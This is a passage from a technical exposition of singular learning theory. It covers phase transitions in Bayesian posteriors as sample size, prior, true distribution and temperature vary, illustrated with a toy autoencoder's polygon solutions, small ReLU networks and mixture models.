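Each phase can be drawn as a point, with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis. For a given t, points with the same value of tL + λ lie on a straight line of slope −1/t. Minimising tL + λ means sliding this line down and to the left until it touches the last point. That point must lie on the lower-left boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. As n grows, the line becomes flatter, and the point it touches moves along the boundary from the phase with the lowest λ to the one with the lowest loss.

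Consider four phases:

| Phase | λ | L | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.60 | up to n ≈ 90 |
| Q | 4 | 0.50 | from 90 to 198 |
| R | 6 | 0.46 | never |
| S | 7 | 0.42 | from 198 |

Phase R fits better than Q and is simpler than S, but on a plot of loss against λ it lies above the straight line from Q to S. A phase on that line with λ = 6 would have a loss of 0.447. At the sample size where R's better fit makes up for its extra complexity relative to Q, S already has more posterior mass than either.

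The four phases form six pairs, and each pair swaps rank once at n > e. Only the swaps from P to Q and from Q to S are global. R overtakes Q at about n = 282, when each holds less than half a percent of the posterior, so a researcher sampling from it would hardly notice.

Chen and colleagues derive the matching condition on the order of transitions, which is that the slope ΔL/Δλ must increase (become less negative) along any sequence of switches at increasing n. From P to Q the loss falls by 0.05 per unit of λ, and from Q to S by only 0.027, so the second switch adds more complexity for each unit of loss removed. If two successive slopes are nearly the same, the phase between them has the highest posterior probability over only a narrow range of n, and when the two crossovers overlap it may never hold a majority.

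The rule is less reliable when the constants differ. At the switch from Q to S, R's free energy is only 2.6 higher than theirs. A prior density 14 times higher around R would close that gap. A larger number of equivalent copies could also close it, since the 720 orderings of six hidden units lower the free energy by 6.6. A point well above the boundary is therefore unlikely ever to have the lowest free energy, but a point slightly above it might.

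### Large-sample formulas at moderate sample sizes

The equation for n_cr applies a large-n expansion at finite n, and Watanabe observes that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

Watanabe's 2022 paper shows that the random part of the constant term does not shrink as n grows. An error of one unit in the free energy gap moves n_cr by about n_cr/s samples. This shift is 39 samples for phases A and B and 126 for the two wells, where it is larger than n_cr.

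Chen and colleagues examine the effect in their small network, where Δλ and Δc are typically about 1 and ΔL is about −0.01. For one transition, including their estimate of Δc moves the predicted critical size from 327 to 380. They consider such shifts tolerable at several hundred samples. At much lower n, small changes in λ or c can create or remove a transition, and they do not claim that the transitions predicted in that range exist.

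Better estimates of the complexity penalty do not determine the constant-order terms in the free energy. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) proposed WBIC, the average of the total loss over a posterior with inverse temperature 1/log n. WBIC matches the free energy to leading order without requiring λ in advance, even if no parameter reproduces the true distribution. But *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* notes that WBIC, like the ordinary BIC, differs from the true free energy by an amount of constant order.

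A more serious error can arise when the learning coefficient describes a scale that the posterior has not yet reached. For example, adding a small quadratic term to the quartic well makes its excess loss 0.01 + w⁴ + 0.01w². Very close to the bottom, the quadratic term is larger than w⁴, so strictly speaking λ is now 1/2, the same as in the other well. Since Δλ = 0, only the difference in constants delays the switch to the better-fitting well. The correct Gaussian constants give Δc = ½ log 100 ≈ 2.3, and the formula predicts a switch at n = 230.

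Numerical integration gives a switching sample size of about 118. At that sample size the posterior spreads over a range of w in which w⁴ is mostly larger than 0.01w², so the well behaves almost as though its coefficient were 1/4. The quadratic term takes over only when n is well above 10,000. Using the exact local learning coefficient and the exact constants therefore gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of two, while the formally incorrect λ = 1/4 gives nearly the right one. The switch depends on the complexity at excess losses of about 1/n_cr, which can differ from the limiting value.

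The formula does better in Chen and colleagues' small network, where the clearest transition, predicted at 601 samples, appears between 600 and 700.

### Fluctuations between datasets

These calculations use the true loss L and so leave out the √n fluctuations of the sample loss. Let σ² be the variance, for one observation, of the log-likelihood ratio between the two solutions. B's fit advantage then has mean n|ΔL| and standard deviation σ√n, so the fluctuation is small relative to the mean only if

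n ≫ σ²/ΔL².

How strict this condition is depends on how close the better phase comes to the true distribution. When B nearly reproduces that distribution, σ² is about 2|ΔL|, and the condition becomes n|ΔL| ≫ 2. At the critical sample size, n|ΔL| equals Δλ log n_cr, apart from the constant, so the fluctuations are relatively small when Δλ log n_cr is much larger than 2. For phases A and B, Δλ log n_cr is about 20, and the standard deviation is still 31% of the fit advantage.

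The resulting shift of a couple of hundred samples is larger than the 175 samples over which the crossover takes place. Phase shares averaged over many datasets therefore change more gradually than they would in any single dataset. The critical sample size computed from L is best read as a typical value, not a prediction for one dataset.

If both phases misfit the data in different ways, σ² can be large while ΔL is tiny. Suppose σ² = 0.5, ΔL = −0.003 and Δλ = 3, with equal constants. The formula gives n_cr ≈ 9,100. At that sample size, the complexity penalty and the average fit advantage are both 27, but the standard deviation of the fit advantage is 67, so chance influences the ranking more than the complexity difference does. As observations arrive, the log odds follow a random walk with a slow drift towards B, and the two phases can swap rank several times. The drift clearly outweighs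 the noise only when n is well above 55,000.

In the limiting case, as with the two mirror-image sigmoids, the losses are equal and random fluctuations in the data determine which solution holds the posterior mass. Nagayasu and Watanabe show that the coefficient of log n in the average free energy becomes a weighted average of the two learning coefficients, where each weight is the probability that the corresponding solution fits a random dataset better than the other. At large n, a lower learning coefficient no longer gives a solution a systematic advantage, because it lowers the free energy only by order log n, while the random difference in fit is of order √n.

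## Polygon solutions in a small autoencoder: a transition predicted and observed

Testing the formula for n_cr requires a network whose phases have known losses and learning coefficients, and whose posterior a computer can sample. Chen and colleagues used a version of the toy model of superposition, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

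### The network and its data

The network is an autoencoder, which tries to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Here six numbers go in, the hidden layer holds two, and six come out:

f(x, w) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. The loss L is the average of ‖x − f(x, w)‖², the squared distance between input and output.

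Each input has six entries, exactly one of which is non-zero. The position of that entry is chosen uniformly at random, and its value μ is uniform between 0 and 1. Cook (2025), in *Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective*, finds the example contrived but compares it to text, where using one word excludes the others. The data lie along the axes of six-dimensional space, and the network has to learn a two-dimensional representation of those axes.

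Each column W_i of the matrix is an arrow in that picture. An input of size μ in position i becomes the point μW_i, and output j is ReLU(μ W_i·W_j + b_j). Ideally output i equals μ and the other five are zero. The dot product W_i·W_j is positive when the angle between two arrows is below 90°, so nearby arrows interfere with each other. At 90° or more they don't interfere, provided the bias is not positive, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

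Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, therefore reproduce four of the inputs perfectly. A fifth arrow must be less than 90° from at least one of them. The network can represent only those four inputs, or add more arrows and use negative biases to suppress some of the resulting interference.

### Polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues used their exact loss formula to show that several regular polygons are critical points, where every first derivative of the loss is zero. The tips of the active arrows form the corners of the polygon. Three of these solutions matter most for the transition:

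- In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 stand 72° apart with biases of −0.28, and the sixth output is always zero.
- The 5+-gon has the same five arrows, but the sixth arrow has length zero and the sixth bias is 1/12.
- In the 6-gon, all six arrows have length 1.32 and stand 60° apart, with biases of −0.62.

The value 1/12 is the average of the sixth input over the whole dataset, since that input is active one time in six and averages 1/2 when active. So the 5+-gon always outputs this average for the input it doesn't encode.

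Adding a sixth arrow lowers the network's average loss. The 5-gon has a mean squared error of about 0.016 on each of its five inputs and 1/3 on the one it ignores, which averages to 0.0687. The 6-gon has an error of 0.048 on every input, which is three times the 5-gon's error on the five inputs but one seventh of its error on the ignored one. The constant guess in the 5+-gon lowers the 5-gon's loss by 1/144, to 0.0618.

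Chen and colleagues list 18 families for six inputs, most of them variants of the 4-gon in which some outputs are dead or have positive biases. They do not claim that the list is complete.

### Learning coefficients from free directions

The three solutions are minimally singular, so the learning coefficient is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. With 18 parameters this means

λ = (18 − number of free directions)/2.

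Rotating all the arrows together leaves the dot products and the output unchanged, so every polygon has at least one direction in which the loss stays constant. For the 6-gon, the second derivatives show that the loss rises in the other 17 directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

The 5-gon has three more free directions. Its sixth bias can take any negative value, and the two coordinates of its sixth arrow can vary as long as the arrow is short enough that it neither activates the sixth output nor disturbs the other five. That leaves 14 directions in which the loss rises, so λ = 7.

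The 5+-gon does not have this freedom. Moving the sixth bias away from 1/12 makes the constant guess worse, and lengthening the sixth arrow makes the guess vary with the other inputs. Only the rotation remains free, and λ is 8.5 again.

| Solution | Free directions | λ | Loss L | Constant c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5+-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

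The 5+-gon is thus as complex as the 6-gon in the theory's sense, although it encodes one fewer input. Three of its parameters must be set precisely for a small improvement in fit.

The last column gives the prior's contribution, half the sum of the squared parameters. The 5-gon's value is a lower bound, because a large negative sixth bias would add to the sum. The 6-gon's longer arrows and stronger biases make its prior density about 16 times lower than the 5-gon's.

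### Predicting the switch from five corners to six

From the 5-gon to the 6-gon, ΔL = −0.02055, Δλ = 1.5 and Δc = 2.7535. Setting the free energies equal gives

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

and the solution is n_cr = 601. With equal constants it would be 445, so the prior delays the predicted switch by about 150 samples.

If these two phases hold all the mass, the predicted share of the 5-gon is 90% at 480 samples, 50% at 601 and 10% at 720. This crossover is much sharper than in the two-well example because the learning coefficients differ by six times as much.

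The 5+-gon never has the most posterior mass. It has more than the 6-gon until about n = 200, entirely because of its higher prior density, since the two have the same λ. At that point the 5-gon has roughly 700 times as much mass as either. The 5+-gon fits better than the 5-gon and overtakes it at about n = 1,600, but by then each has only a few billionths of the mass and the 6-gon has nearly all the rest. On a plot of loss against λ, the 5+-gon lies directly above the 6-gon, so with equal constants it could not lead at any sample size.

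### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior to see where it concentrates. They used the No-U-Turn sampler, which explores parameter space by simulating a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior, and put a standard normal prior on all 18 parameters. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain, then ran it for 5,000 more and kept every tenth, which gave 3,000 posterior samples per dataset.

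Each sample was then assigned to a phase according to how many corners the convex hull of the six arrow tips had and how many biases were positive. Samples with five corners were assigned to the 5-gon phase if no bias was positive and to 5+ if one was. Samples with six corners and no positive bias were assigned to the 6-gon phase. The fraction of samples in each phase, averaged over the ten datasets, estimates that phase's occupancy.

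The 5-gon had the largest share below about 600 samples, and the 6-gon had the largest share above about 700. The 5+-gon was present before and after this transition but was always rare.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the sampled networks in each class lay close to the expected polygon. They mapped the networks into the plane with t-SNE, which places similar points near one another, using a measure of similarity that ignored rotations and relabelling of the arrows. They then inspected networks from the clusters. At sample sizes of 500, 700 and 1,000, the networks in the large clusters were close to the 5-gon or the 6-gon. Some of the 5-gons had a visible sixth arrow, but a large negative bias kept its output at zero, so they belonged to the same phase as the other 5-gons.

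The six chains for a dataset also need to agree. At 1,000 samples, every chain spent most of its time in the 6-gon phase but also visited other phases, as expected if they are all sampling the same posterior. This is good evidence that the measured shares reflect the posterior rather than where the chains started.

Networks with fewer inputs gave further tests. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss and no triangle does, so the theory predicts that the 4-gon leads at every sample size, and it did. With five inputs, the loss is 0.0667 for the 4-gon and 0.0158 for the 5-gon. The theory predicts a switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the samples showed one. A 4-gon with one positive bias has a loss of 0.0567, lower than the standard 4-gon's, but is more complex. As predicted, it never led.

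### Where the comparison becomes unreliable

The classification is less reliable at sample sizes below 400. The posterior spreads out, so more posterior samples lie far from any critical point or close to a border between regions. High-loss variants of the 4-gon also begin to take up a noticeable share of the posterior, and there may be other uncatalogued ones. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the occupancy curves between 100 and 400, even where theory and experiment appear to agree.

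The theory is weaker at small n as well, because it depends on the 4-gons. Their arrows are exactly 90° apart and their biases are exactly zero, so a small change can push an output to either side of the kink in ReLU. This makes the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach. With four inputs, this gives four candidate values for the learning coefficient of the standard 4-gon, from 4 to 5.5. Chen and colleagues list the same four values for five inputs. If those values hold, the predicted switch to the 5-gon could lie between about 190 and 380 samples.

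With six inputs, the 4-gons have no theoretical values of λ, only numerical estimates. Where the true value is known, the estimator is fairly close for the 5-gon (7.7 against 7) and the 6-gon (9.0 against 8.5), but less accurate for the 5+-gon (9.9 against 8.5). For the 4-gon with one positive bias it gives 5.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The predicted switch from that solution to the 5-gon at 380 samples is based on an assumed Δλ of 2. Using the estimate of 5.8 instead gives Δλ = 1.2 and a critical size of about 240 samples.

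The sampler works poorly at large sample sizes. At n = 4,000, the phases are so concentrated that chains rarely move between them. Most of the chains started near the 5+-gon and stayed there. Only one chain that started there reached the 6-gon. The proportions therefore reflect where the chains started more than they reflect the posterior.

The transition between 600 and 700 avoids these problems. All three learning coefficients are exact, the loss is analytic around the solutions, and the chains still mix. The remaining doubts are about the likelihood and the constants in the prediction.

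### A missing factor of one half

Chen and colleagues define the model by a Gaussian likelihood with unit variance, proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x, w)‖²), so the negative log-likelihood of one observation is half the squared error plus a constant. But the losses in the table, and hence ΔL = −0.02055, are calculated from the full squared error, without the factor of ½. If the sampler used the stated likelihood, the correct difference is −0.01028.

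This matters because the posterior depends on the loss only through the product nL. Halving L and doubling n leaves nL unchanged, so a switch at n = 601 should move to about 1,200. The formula gives a slightly higher value, 1,317, if we halve ΔL but keep Δc = 2.7535, because Δc should also change when the loss is rescaled. Both values are far from the observed 600 to 700.

The discrepancy has two simple explanations. The sampling code may have used the full squared error, in which case the stated likelihood is a mistake and the prediction is unaffected. Or the code may have used the likelihood as stated, and another error in the prediction happens to offset the missing factor. Checking the sampling code would show which is right. Susan Wei, a co-author, still lists the paper by Chen and colleagues as a preprint from October 2023, with no corrected version. Cook's program for generating similar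 data includes adjustable noise but no likelihood, so it doesn't settle the question either.

The constant terms could contain an offsetting error, because the estimate Δc = 2.7535 leaves out curvature. For an excess loss of a·u², the Gaussian integral is √(π/(na)), which equals the formula's 1/√n only if a = π. The loss here is much flatter, and the second derivatives of the exact loss at both polygons give an average a of roughly 1/18 for the three extra directions in which the 6-gon is constrained. Each direction contributes about 7.5/√n, so together they lower the 6-gon's free energy by 3 log 7.5, or about 6, compared with the published estimate.

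The 5-gon's three free directions add a smaller correction of the same sign. They are free only while the sixth arrow stays short, which limits the volume they contribute. Together, the corrections change Δc from 2.75 to about −4 or −5. This lowers the predicted switch to between 100 and 200 samples with the full squared error, or between 200 and 400 with half the squared error.

These figures are rough, since a Gaussian approximation is doubtful at a few hundred samples. Both are below the observed value, but the one from the stated likelihood is closer.

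Sampling noise may account for some of the remaining gap. The 5-gon phase includes networks that ignore any one of the six inputs. In a particular dataset, one input will be rarer or smaller than average, and the 5-gons that ignore it will have a loss below its expected value. The 6-gon ignores no input, so this effect favours the 5-gon and delays the switch. The noise also varies between datasets. For a fixed choice of ignored input, the difference in total squared error between the two polygons has a standard deviation of about 4 at n = 601. If the likelihood uses the full squared error, that is enough to move the switch by more than 200 samples in either direction, and averaging over ten datasets reduces the uncertainty to about 75 samples.

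The experiment supports the existence and direction of the transition more strongly than the number 601. The posterior moved from a simpler polygon to a more complex one with lower loss, at a sample size in the hundreds. But the close numerical match depends on an unresolved factor of two in the loss and on a constant that leaves out terms of several units.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) used the same kind of toy model but studied training by gradient descent, so its results don't test the switch in the posterior. It compared changes in free energy with the time between transitions in 60 training runs. The sign of the fitted slope depended on how transitions were detected, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

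## Changing the true distribution, the prior or the temperature

The posterior also depends on the true distribution, the prior and the inverse temperature β. Changing any of these at a fixed sample size can move posterior mass between phases. If θ is the quantity that varies, the free energy gap between phases A and B is

nΔL(θ) + Δλ log n + Δc(θ),

and the switch occurs where this gap is zero. It is the same condition as for n_cr, solved for θ instead of n.

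### Minima that exchange rank or merge

The transitions that occur as n grows are first-order because the lowest free energy has a kink where the free energies of two minima that remain separate cross.

Two minima can also merge. Carroll gives the example of an excess loss (w + a)²(w − a)⁴. For positive a, it has one minimum at −a with λ = 1/2 and another at a with λ = 1/4. When a reaches zero, the excess loss becomes w⁶, with a single minimum with λ = 1/6. Carroll classifies the merger as second-order because the solution moves continuously. Carroll also counts the appearance or disappearance of a single minimum as second-order.

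With finite data, the two wells merge in the posterior before a reaches zero. The barrier between them is about 1.4a⁶ high, and parameters with an excess loss below about 1/n keep appreciable weight. At n = 1,000, the barrier drops below 1/n once a is less than about 0.3, and the posterior then covers both wells and the space between them.

### Rotating one node towards another

Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes a 2021 master's thesis in which changing the true distribution produced phase transitions in small ReLU networks. The networks have one hidden layer and two inputs, drawn uniformly from the square [−1, 1]². Each hidden node outputs q·ReLU(v·x + b), where x is the input, v is the vector of the node's two incoming weights, b is its bias and q is its outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the node outputs and a constant.

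In one experiment, the model and the true network both have two nodes. The true nodes have incoming weights (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, sin θ), with biases of −1/3. These weight vectors point in opposite directions at θ = 0 and in the same direction at θ = π/2. At π/2, a single node with twice the weight gives the same output as the pair, so the model needs only one of its nodes.

Carroll multiplied v by |q| to get an effective weight, which stays the same when a node's incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves. Both effective weights have a length near 1 in the two-node phase, while one has a length near 0 and the other near 2 in the one-node phase. For each θ, Carroll ran the No-U-Turn sampler four times under a standard normal prior, took 20,000 samples per run and averaged the results.

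The one-node phase overtook the two-node phase at θ ≈ 1.26, or about 72°. The true nodes still point 36° apart at that angle, so no one-node network fits exactly. The transition is first-order. The one-node phase fits worse but leads because it is simpler.

The learning coefficient λ is not strictly defined here, because the loss of a ReLU network is not analytic. But Watanabe proved an upper bound on the free energy that replaces λ with half the number of parameters in the smallest sufficient network. Each node has four parameters and the constant adds one, so a two-node network has nine parameters and a one-node network has five. The two bounds differ by 2 log n, or 13.8 at n = 1,000. The true difference is probably closer to 1.5 log n, because each node can be rescaled along one direction without changing the function. That leaves seven directions that change the function with two nodes,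 and four with one.

The one-node network's error shrinks quickly as δ = π/2 − θ approaches zero. One node can approximate the pair closely except in a narrow band where the nodes switch on. The width of the band and the error inside it are both proportional to δ, which gives a mean squared error of about δ³/12. At the critical δ, n times this error balances a penalty proportional to log n, so the critical δ shrinks roughly like (log n / n)^(1/3). Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples would roughly halve the critical δ.

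Carroll suspected that the prior, which is centred on zero, might also favour the one-node phase. But at θ = π/2 the smallest possible sum of squared parameters is about 4.2 in both phases, so the highest prior density is about the same in each. Carroll repeated the experiment with a wider prior and found the same behaviour, although the sampling chains became unstable.

### Rescaling a node until a solution stops fitting

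Carroll's other experiment uses three true nodes that point at 60°, 180° and 300°, again with biases of −1/3. The incoming weight of the node at 180° has length ϑ, which Carroll varied from 1 to 3, and the other two incoming weights have length 1.

At ϑ = 1 the three weight vectors add up to zero, which allows a second exact solution. If z_i is the input to node i, the three z_i add up to −1 for every data point. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) for any number z, changing the sign of every z_i and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves the output unchanged. In the middle of the square, all three nodes are off in the original solution but on in the second, where their outputs add up to 1 and cancel the 1 subtracted from the constant.

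When ϑ exceeds 1, the sum of the z_i becomes (1 − ϑ)x_1 − 1, where x_1 is the first input. The constant cannot compensate for the term that varies with x_1, so the reversed solution no longer fits exactly.

The reversed solution never held most of the posterior mass, even at ϑ = 1. Its samples disappeared at ϑ ≈ 2, which Carroll classifies as a second-order transition in which a phase is destroyed. The evidence for this classification is weak because the leading phase stays the same throughout, so the lowest free energy has no kink at ϑ ≈ 2. The reversed phase's share also falls smoothly, roughly like exp(−nΔL), so the value of ϑ at which it disappears from Carroll's 80,000 samples depends on n and on the number of samples. The experiment shows a solution losing its posterior mass as it stops fitting, but it doesn't show two minima merging.

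### Priors that shift the constant term

A smooth prior with positive density everywhere affects c but not λ. Under a normal prior with standard deviation σ, its main contribution to c is half the sum of the squared weights, divided by σ². For the 5-gon and 6-gon in Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises their estimate of Δc from 2.75 to 11.0. This moves the predicted switch from 601 to about 1,040 samples.

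The same formula also gives a transition at fixed n as the prior width σ changes. With 800 samples, the posterior favours the 6-gon at σ = 1 and the 5-gon when σ falls below about 0.66. Errors in the estimate of Δc affect these numbers, but the direction of the change is clear because a narrower prior penalises the 6-gon's larger weights more heavily. For any fixed σ, the prior's effect becomes negligible as n grows.

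### Emptying or duplicating a mixture component

A prior that falls to zero or rises to infinity at a solution can change the learning coefficient. The standard example is a mixture model, which describes data as coming from several groups. Its density is Σ p_j g(x|γ_j), where the weights p_j sum to 1 and γ_j holds the d parameters of component j. The usual prior on the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to the product of the p_j^(α−1). This prior is uniform at α = 1, and the smaller α is, the more prior mass it puts where some weights are near zero.

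If the model has one component too many, it can still reproduce the true distribution by giving the extra component zero weight, which leaves that component's d parameters free. The extra component can also duplicate a true one, and the two can then split the true component's weight in any proportion.

An extra component of small weight p changes the density in proportion to p, so the excess loss grows like p². It stays below about 1/n only if p is below about n^(−1/2). The Dirichlet prior gives this range a mass proportional to n^(−α/2), so emptying the component adds (α/2) log n to the free energy. The general formula for λ gives the same coefficient, since (h + 1)/(2k) = α/2 when k = 1 and h = α − 1.

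Duplication tolerates larger errors. If the two copies move apart while their weighted average stays fixed, the density changes only in proportion to the square of their separation. The excess loss then grows as the fourth power of the separation, so the copies can be about n^(−1/4) apart in each of d directions. The prior mass of this range is proportional to n^(−d/4), which adds (d/4) log n to the free energy. Emptying therefore adds less than duplication when α < d/2, and more when α > d/2.

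Rousseau and Mengersen's *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* proved this threshold in 2011 for any number of extra components. If every component's α is below d/2, the total weight of the extra components almost certainly falls to around n^(−1/2). If every α is above d/2, at least two components merge and both keep substantial weight. They conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit at exactly d/2. They note that this is one of the few cases where the prior still matters with unlimited data.

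At realistic sample sizes, the transition in α is gradual. Apart from a constant factor, the odds of emptying rather than duplication grow like n^((d−2α)/4). For d = 1 and α = 0.1, this factor is only about 4 at a thousand samples and 16 at a million. In a simulation with d = 1, *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) found that the posterior number of clusters stopped changing once α fell below the predicted 0.5. With 300 data points, the posterior concentrated on three clusters.

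The (d/4) log n penalty for duplicating a component applies when no change in the components' other parameters can compensate for their separation. This condition fails for Gaussians whose mean and variance are both free. A mixture of two Gaussians with nearby means looks much like a single, slightly wider Gaussian, so making both copies narrower cancels most of the error and the penalty is smaller. Rousseau and Mengersen recommend α < 1 for such mixtures, since d = 2, but the real threshold is probably lower.

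A Dirichlet process mixture does not fix the number of components in advance. It is the limit, as M goes to infinity, of models with M components and a Dirichlet parameter of α/M for each component. Whatever the value of α, α/M falls below d/2 once M is large enough. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026) proves an analogous emptying result without any condition on α.

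### The threshold under variational Bayes

Variational Bayes replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form. For mixtures, this form treats the parameters as independent of which component each data point belongs to. The approximate posterior over a duplicated component's parameters then has a width of about n^(−1/2), as if the memberships were known, instead of the exact posterior's n^(−1/4). These parameters add (d/2) log n to the free energy, and fixing how the two copies share their weight adds another (1/2) log n. An empty component has a weight of about 1/n, which adds α log n.

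| | Exact posterior | Variational Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of emptying | (α/2) log n | α log n |
| Cost of duplicating | (d/4) log n | ((d + 1)/2) log n |
| Emptying is cheaper when | α < d/2 | α < (d + 1)/2 |

In *Phase Transition in Variational Bayes Learning and Optimal Design of Prior Distribution*, Kaji (2011) reports that Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe bounded the variational free energy of a wide class of mixtures in 2006. As functions of α, their bounds have a kink that indicates a transition, and comparing free energies places it at (d + 1)/2. For α between d/2 and (d + 1)/2, the exact posterior uses a redundant component to duplicate another, while the variational approximation empties it. Counting the occupied components would therefore give different answers under the two methods, even with unlimited data.

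Kaji found a similar transition in mixtures for binary data, where the transition also depends on the prior for the parameters inside each component. *Statistical Learning Theory of Parameter-Restricted Singular Models* (Hayashi, 2021) reports that the exact and variational thresholds also differ for non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by a product of two matrices without negative entries.

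### Weight decay

Weight decay adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. For a mean squared error over n samples with unit noise, it corresponds to a normal prior with variance σ², where γ = 1/(nσ²). If σ is fixed, γ shrinks as n grows, whereas fixing γ makes the prior stronger in proportion to n, so it never becomes negligible relative to the loss.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, studied how the lowest point of this combined loss changes with γ. They analysed deep linear networks, whose layers multiply by weights but have no ReLU or other nonlinearity. A simplified version with one input shows the mechanism. Suppose the network has D hidden layers and all its weights equal b, so its output is b^(D+1) x. If x² averages 1 and xy averages s, where y is the target, the combined loss is, up to a constant,

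b^(2D+2) − 2s b^(D+1) + (D + 1)γb².

With no hidden layer, the minimum is at b = s/(1 + γ), which changes smoothly with γ. With one hidden layer, the loss is b⁴ − 2(s − γ)b². For γ < s, the best b is √(s − γ), which falls continuously to zero at γ = s and stays there. The lowest loss is −(s − γ)² for γ < s and zero for γ ≥ s. Its first derivative in γ is continuous at γ = s but its second derivative jumps, so the transition is second-order.

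With two hidden layers and s = 1, the loss is b⁶ − 2b³ + 3γb². The b² term is the largest near zero, so b = 0 is a local minimum for every positive γ. Another minimum, at positive b, has lower loss until γ ≈ 0.397. The best b then jumps from 0.79 to 0, so the transition is first-order.

Ziyin and Ueda proved that the full networks behave the same way. With one hidden layer, the transition is at γ = ‖E[xy]‖, the strength of the correlation between input and target. With two or more hidden layers, the transition is first-order, but its position has no known formula. In simulations of linear networks, they found transitions near γ = 0.45 for one hidden layer and near 0.15 for two. They observed the same types of transition in nonlinear networks.

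These results concern the mode of the posterior, the single parameter with the highest density, not the distribution of posterior mass. Ziyin and Ueda take a zero-temperature limit in which the volume around each minimum has no effect. The learning coefficient therefore has no effect either, and the size of the weights is the only measure of complexity. Ziyin and Ueda show that the balance between fit and a prior can produce transitions, but they do not test the singular model selection principle.

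Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner connect such transitions to saddle points of the loss in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025). They vary the strength of weight decay to explore the loss around trained networks. In networks that classify handwritten digits, they find that saddle points induce transitions between solutions that encode different sets of digits. This result also concerns the shape of the loss rather than posterior mass.

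### Sample size and temperature as a product

At inverse temperature β, the posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)). If the population loss L replaces L_n, then n and β appear only as the product nβ, and the local free energy is

nβL + λ log(nβ) + c.

The posterior for 601 samples at β = 1 is then identical to that for 6,010 samples at β = 0.1. The predicted switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon occurs at nβ ≈ 601, whatever the individual values of n and β. With 2,000 samples, the 6-gon leads at β = 1, but the 5-gon leads once β falls below about 0.30.

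For a real dataset, the two changes are not quite equivalent. Random fluctuations in the total log-likelihood grow like √n, and β multiplies them, so at fixed nβ the scaled fluctuations shrink like 1/√n. With 6,010 samples at β = 0.1, the fluctuations in the free energy gap are about a third as large as with 601 samples at β = 1. Researchers with a large dataset can locate the transition more precisely by varying β than by repeatedly training on small subsets.

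Samplers also use low values of β to move more easily between phases.

### Consequences for estimates of λ

The product nβ also matters when researchers estimate learning coefficients. According to Levine, parameters sampled at β = 1/log n have a total loss nL_n that is, on average, about λ log n above the minimum. Dividing this excess by log n gives an estimate of λ. But at this temperature nβ is n/log n, which reaches 601 only at about 5,100 samples. Between 601 and about 5,100 samples, the estimate therefore uses a posterior that is mostly in the 5-gon phase, even though the ordinary posterior is mostly in the 6-gon phase.

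At n = 3,000, for example, nβ is about 375, and the 5-gon should hold about 98% of the mass that the two phases share. The average of nL_n is then about 261, compared with a minimum of 145 at the 6-gon. The resulting estimate of λ is 14.6, although λ is 7 for the 5-gon and 8.5 for the 6-gon. Most of the excess comes from the 5-gon's higher loss, not from the complexity of either solution. WBIC, which uses this average as its estimate of the free energy, is also much too high, since nL + λ log n is only about 213 for the 6-gon.

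Researchers usually estimate the local learning coefficient by keeping the sampler close to one trained solution. This avoids the error as long as the sampler stays in the right phase. The temperature still determines how finely the estimate resolves the shape of the loss, because the sampler mostly visits parameters with an excess loss of about 1/(nβ). For the quartic well with a small added quadratic term, the quadratic term dominates only above about 10,000 samples at β = 1, and above about 117,000 at β = 1/log n.

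The estimate also depends on the size of the region sampled. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) measured local learning coefficients for seven components of a language model at three radii and five inverse temperatures, ranging from 100 to 1,000,000. At the smallest radius, the estimates matched a purely quadratic approximation to within 1.2% at every temperature. A sampler confined to such a small region cannot detect flatness that appears only outside it.

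### Transitions in β

We can also look for transitions by sampling at many values of β. The derivative of a function's posterior average with respect to β is the function's covariance with the log-likelihood, and the second derivative of log Z is the variance of the log-likelihood. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) compares this variance to specific heat in physics. When two phases coexist, the difference between their losses adds to the variance. For the 5-gon and 6-gon at n = 601 and β = 1, the predicted variance is about 37, compared with 7 or 8.5 within a single phase.

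Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, sampled the tempered posteriors of three models over a wide range of β, where β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. The models were a symmetric mixture of two Gaussians, a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, and a network with ten hidden units. For each model, Plummer tracked a quantity that describes the structure in use, such as the effective number of active hidden units, and β times that quantity's variance.

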